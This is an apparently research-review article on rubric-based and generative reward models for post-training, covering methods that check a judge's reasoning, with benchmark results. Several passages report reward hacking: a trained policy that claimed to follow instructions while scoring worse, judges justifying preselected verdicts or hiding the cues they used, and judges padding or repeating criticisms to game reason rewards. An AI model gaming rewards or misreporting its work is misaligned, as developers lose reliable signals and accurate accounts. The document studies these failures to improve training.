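*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricArmor, a method that tries to find the missing criteria in advance. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric. If a judge gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

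For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The fix is to add a check for the wrong location.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, a judge using the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. For ordinary chat, the gain over one-attempt rubrics was smaller, from 64.4% to 68.5%. The researchers report that training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

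A reward model's training results matter more than its accuracy at picking the better of two answers. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tested reward models that write their own rubrics and compare answers in pairs. Training with the most accurate one produced a policy that claimed to have followed its instructions but scored below the untrained model on IFEval, which tests instruction following. RubricArmor also depends on the quality judge to recognise a defect, so it can't repair one that all its models overlook.

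### Where rubrics suit conversation

Rubrics are most useful when people can say in advance what a good answer must contain. If a user describes chest pain spreading to one arm, physicians can agree that the reply should tell her to call an ambulance and shouldn't suggest waiting until morning. Replies to requests with stated constraints are even easier to judge. If a user wants a message to her sister that is under 80 words and doesn't use the word "money", a program can check both.

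Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine such programs with a rubric and an overall grade. When the three have equal weight, a reply that scores 0.9 on the rubric, 0.5 on the code checks and 0.4 overall gets a reward of 0.6. They gradually reduce the weight of the overall grade during training. Training with this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 29.4% to 35.9% on IFBench, another test of instruction following, and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative-writing benchmark.

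They include the overall grade because criteria marked one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together, which matters a great deal in personal advice. Suppose a rubric for the quarrel gives credit for mentioning a letter, a phone call, a cousin who could help, an apology and the option of waiting. A reply that lists all five gets full marks. One that recommends a short letter, and explains why a call might go badly after three weeks of silence, meets perhaps two of the criteria, though it may be the better advice. A developer could add a criterion that the reply should recommend one course of action, but the judge would still have to decide whether that course was sensible.

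## Does it help to check the judge's reasoning?

Even with a good rubric, a judge can reach its verdict carelessly. A developer who trains the judge can try to prevent this by checking the reasons it gives. Such checks are possible with generative reward models, such as the one DeepSeek used for V4, because they write out their reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists *Generative Verifiers* (2024) among the papers that began the shift to such models, and RM-R1 (2025) among the papers on training them with reinforcement learning.

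In the usual training, the judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes an assessment and picks an answer. It earns 1 if its pick matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. This is outcome supervision, and as in maths, wrong steps can lead to a right answer. Lucky guesses are more common here because there are only two possible verdicts. A judge that understands half of the comparisons and guesses on the rest is right 75% of the time, and a third of its right verdicts are lucky. If annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time, always picking the longer answer would earn more than guessing, so training would encourage it.

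### Matching the judge's reasons to people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges' reasons match those of experts. It used HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons in which expert annotators also explained their choices. GPT-5 split 1,000 of these explanations into specific points, about four per comparison, and dropped vague ones. The judge then listed its own reasons, and another language model matched them to the experts'. Each reason could match only one other, so a broad remark couldn't get credit for several specific points.

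In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The experts preferred the second answer. They noted that the first omits the name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second doesn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second answer, but its reasons were that the answer had the label "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and separated the advertisements clearly. It matched none of the experts' four points. The stronger o3 checked the lengths and matched three of them.

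Over the whole set, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched only about half as many of the experts' reasons as the other model did. The best of 19 models matched only about 40%. These figures may understate the quality of the models' reasons, because a model can identify a real flaw that the experts didn't mention.

Wang and colleagues then used the matches to train judges with GRPO. The reward is

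$$R = V \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{matched}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k}$$

where V is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of expert reasons, and k is the position of each matched reason in the judge's list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge matches three of them, in positions 1, 3 and 4. The fractions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and dividing their sum by four gives 0.60. If the same three come in positions 3, 4 and 5, after two irrelevant reasons, the reward is 0.36. A wrong verdict earns nothing in either case. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted them.

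Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse. The judge matched 25% of expert reasons before this training and 21% after it, whereas the combined reward raised the share to 37%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of those listed, which suggests that the judge often picked a winner first and then justified its choice.

This contrasts with Fan and colleagues' results in maths, where a model learned to find wrong steps when rewarded for predicting the outcome. The results probably differ because superficial features such as length predict people's preferences better than they predict whether a solution is correct.

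### Equal accuracy, unsound reasons

In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says that they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and gives advice in bullet points, while the other explains the biology of anxiety and tells them to practise more. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because the list is easier to scan. The same judge might prefer a cold reply with bullet points to a kind one without them, and a policy trained on its preferences could learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

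Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check whether judges' explanations identified the decisive points in a reference explanation. They compared RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B chose the preferred answer 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%. But the explanations were unsound for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B was therefore right for sound reasons on only 31% of the comparisons, and Qwen3-14B on 44%.

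The team then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. The training reward rose in both runs, but the policy's benchmark results kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The two judges differ in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse.

Across judges, the rate of correct verdicts with sound reasons correlated strongly with the trained policies' average performance (0.92 to 0.96), while verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. But only a handful of judges were tested, and most were versions of the same two Qwen models.

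Stronger judges generally gave sounder reasons. On HelpSteer3, GPT-5 with extended reasoning gave unsound reasons for 11.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 37.9% for gpt-oss-120b, Liu and colleagues' reference judge.

The R-Align training method gives a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and gpt-oss-120b accepts its reasons. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, this lowered the share of correct verdicts that had unsound reasons from 40.0% to 29.2%. Training on verdicts alone raised that share to 46.9%, even though the judge's accuracy improved.

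### Checking one criterion at a time

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its own rubric, decides which answer is better on each criterion, and then gives an overall verdict. Their method, STEP-GRM, supervises both the choice of criteria and the decisions.

To train its choice of criteria, the judge rereads its own assessment alongside a reference rubric. Training reinforces the words that the rubric makes more probable, so that the judge learns to write similar criteria without seeing a rubric.

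To check the decisions, a separate model called the *probe* is given the two answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's overall verdict, which it could otherwise repeat. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the judge gets one point for a correct verdict plus the share of criteria on which it agrees with the probe. If a judge correctly prefers answer A and rates A better on all four criteria, but the probe agrees on only one, the judge gets 1.25 points instead of 2.

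The method adds the two parts, so a wrong verdict with full agreement on the criteria earns 1 point, the same as a right verdict with no agreement. Wang and colleagues' reward would be zero in both cases.

On HelpSteer3, training on verdicts alone lowered accuracy of decisions on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%, while the full method raised it to 65.8%.

### Grading reasons without a reference

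Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, treat an assessment as a *decision certificate*, an argument that should support its verdict. They grade it from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- *Soundness* is whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
- *Coverage* is the share of important issues that the assessment addresses with valid claims. Another model lists these issues without seeing the assessment.
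- *Decision support* is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

For decision support, each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the verdict is for answer A, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sum_{\text{settled}} w_k d_k - \sum_{\text{unsettled}} w_k\right)$$

where d is 1 if the verified claims show that A is better on that criterion, −1 if they favour B, and 0 for a tie. Criteria that the assessment leaves unsettled count against the verdict. For general questions, correctness and instruction following each weigh 0.30, completeness 0.25 and clarity 0.15. An assessment that shows A is better on the first two and ignores the others scores 0.60. Any score above 0.5 means that the verdict would stand even if B were better on every unsettled criterion. An assessment that establishes only correctness scores 0.30.

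The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a low score on any one pulls it down sharply. In one example, two answers calculate how long light takes to travel a certain distance. One correctly gives 6.62 hours, and the other makes a conversion error and gives about five minutes. Two assessments both favour the correct answer, but one also calls the five-minute result factually correct. Its scores are 0.23 for soundness, 0.50 for coverage and 1 for decision support, for a grade of 0.49. The other assessment identifies the error and gets 0.98.

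Sun and colleagues train the judge to prefer high-graded assessments to low-graded ones. In about 3,000 of their 8,000 training pairs, both assessments reach the same correct verdict. A reward based only on the verdict would score both the same, so the judge would learn nothing from these pairs.

### Better judges

The table compares judges trained on verdicts alone with judges whose training also covered their reasons. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can recognise small differences in content without being misled by style. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts. They can be compared only within a row, because the projects used different data and training methods.

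| Method | Judge | Test | Verdicts alone | Reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | RM-Bench | 73.2 | 74.0 |
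| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Bench | 63.3 | 67.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | RM-Bench | 73.5 | 76.2 |

Every judge improved, though some only slightly. On the chat part of RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues' judges gained 3.4 and 6.2 points, and Sun and colleagues' gained 4.7 and 5.0. Checking the judge's reasoning therefore seems to help with conversation as well as with maths and code.

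### Better policies?

There is less evidence about trained policies. Wang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter policy against each version of their larger judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 62.0% with the judge trained on verdicts alone and 69.1% with the judge trained on verdicts and reasons. On the harder technical questions, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The creative-writing gain is promising, but Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy scored even higher on that part.

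Lai and colleagues' results are more detailed. The next table gives the policy's average score on eight benchmarks and its scores on two of them. WildBench contains difficult requests from real users, and MultiChallenge tests models in conversations with several turns.

| Judge used in training | Average | WildBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 53.9 | 72.8 | 42.9 |
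| 8B, no judge training | 58.1 | 79.4 | 52.8 |
| 8B, verdicts alone | 57.6 | 84.3 | 55.0 |
| 8B, reasons too | 59.7 | 89.2 | 51.7 |
| 14B, no judge training | 59.1 | 83.7 | 58.6 |
| 14B, verdicts alone | 59.4 | 88.1 | 51.7 |
| 14B, reasons too | 61.7 | 92.6 | 55.7 |

Checking the judge's reasoning gave the best average and the best WildBench score with both sizes of judge. But on MultiChallenge, the test closest to a real conversation, the best policy was trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge that had no special training.

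Chen and colleagues used their judge to choose pairs of answers, then trained a policy directly on those pairs. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 56.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 55.1 when an ordinary reward model chose the pairs. The comparison didn't include a judge trained on verdicts alone, so the gain may not come from checking the reasons. Sun and colleagues didn't train a policy.

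### Who supplies the reference reasons?

Wang and colleagues rely on reasons written by people and acknowledge that this limits how far the method can scale. They argue that collecting the reasons adds little work, because annotation projects often ask for them anyway to encourage care. If writing them took three extra minutes per comparison, 10,000 comparisons would cost another $8,000 at the hate-speech study's rate of about $16 an hour, and experts would charge more. A developer would pay this once, because the finished judge doesn't need reference reasons to score a policy's answers.

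Reasons from a language model are cheaper but less trustworthy. For most of their training data, Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro which answer had won and asked it to explain why. If annotators had chosen an answer for its length, Gemini might have given a more respectable reason, and the judge would have learned to repeat it. Gemini also graded the judges' reasons in the tests. Its grades matched human ones well (an F1 of 0.90), but the check covered only 53 cases.

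Sun and colleagues' method needs no reference explanations, but it depends on a model to list the important issues. They chose GPT-4o-mini, which could process their roughly 12,000 comparisons for about $6, assuming 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens for each. On 500 examples with human annotations, it found only 29% of the issues that people had identified. GPT-4o found 30% at about 17 times the price. A judge could therefore get a perfect coverage score while missing most of what people considered important.

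People may also have different good reasons for the same choice. One annotator might prefer a particular reply to the woman who fell out with her sister because it suggests a letter, and another because it doesn't blame anyone. Checking a judge's reasoning against only one of these reasons could penalise a sound assessment. For their creative-writing test, Wang and colleagues removed the comparisons annotators disagreed on, leaving 207 of 350. That makes the test more reliable but removes the kind of disagreement that is common in personal advice.

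### Do the written reasons produce the verdict?

A judge could learn to write better reasons while still choosing the longer answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a paper on judges' explanations, describes earlier experiments in which language models used hidden cues to answer questions but didn't mention those cues in their written reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge's reasons respond to the evidence. In each of 1,000 comparisons, they made a small edit to one answer that changed an important issue, then had the judge assess the pair again. Their training reduced the share of assessments that repeated a now-false claim from 30.5% to 7.3% for the Qwen judge, and from 34.0% to 11.1% for the Llama judge. The reasons clearly depend on what the answers contain, but the judge may not base its verdict on them, and Sun and colleagues say they haven't shown that the explanations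 reflect how the model decides.

The more accurate verdicts are indirect evidence that the training doesn't only change the judge's explanations. If a judge had only learned to write better justifications for the same choices, its accuracy wouldn't have improved.

### Resistance to longer training

The judge can also hack the reward for its reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), judges rewarded for covering human criticisms learned to write far too many criticisms. When the reward also penalised irrelevant criticisms, longer training led the judge to repeat the same one, and its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues' one-to-one matching prevents credit for repetition, but it still does not penalise an irrelevant reason at the end of the list.

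The policies may not have trained for long enough to reveal similar problems. Wang and colleagues trained their policy for only 90 steps, far fewer than Liu and colleagues' policies needed before the reference judge's grades began to rise quickly. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a policy that began to exploit a generative judge only after about six passes through the training data. Lai and colleagues' experiments are a better test, because they used the same settings as the run in which RRM-32B's policy collapsed. But an exploit that also fools the benchmarks' judges could raise the benchmark scores.

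Meeting a reference model's standard for sound reasoning may not be enough either, because a judge can pick up that model's blind spots, as Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges seem to have done. Using human reasons instead might avoid some of these blind spots, but Wang and colleagues' run was too short to show whether it does.
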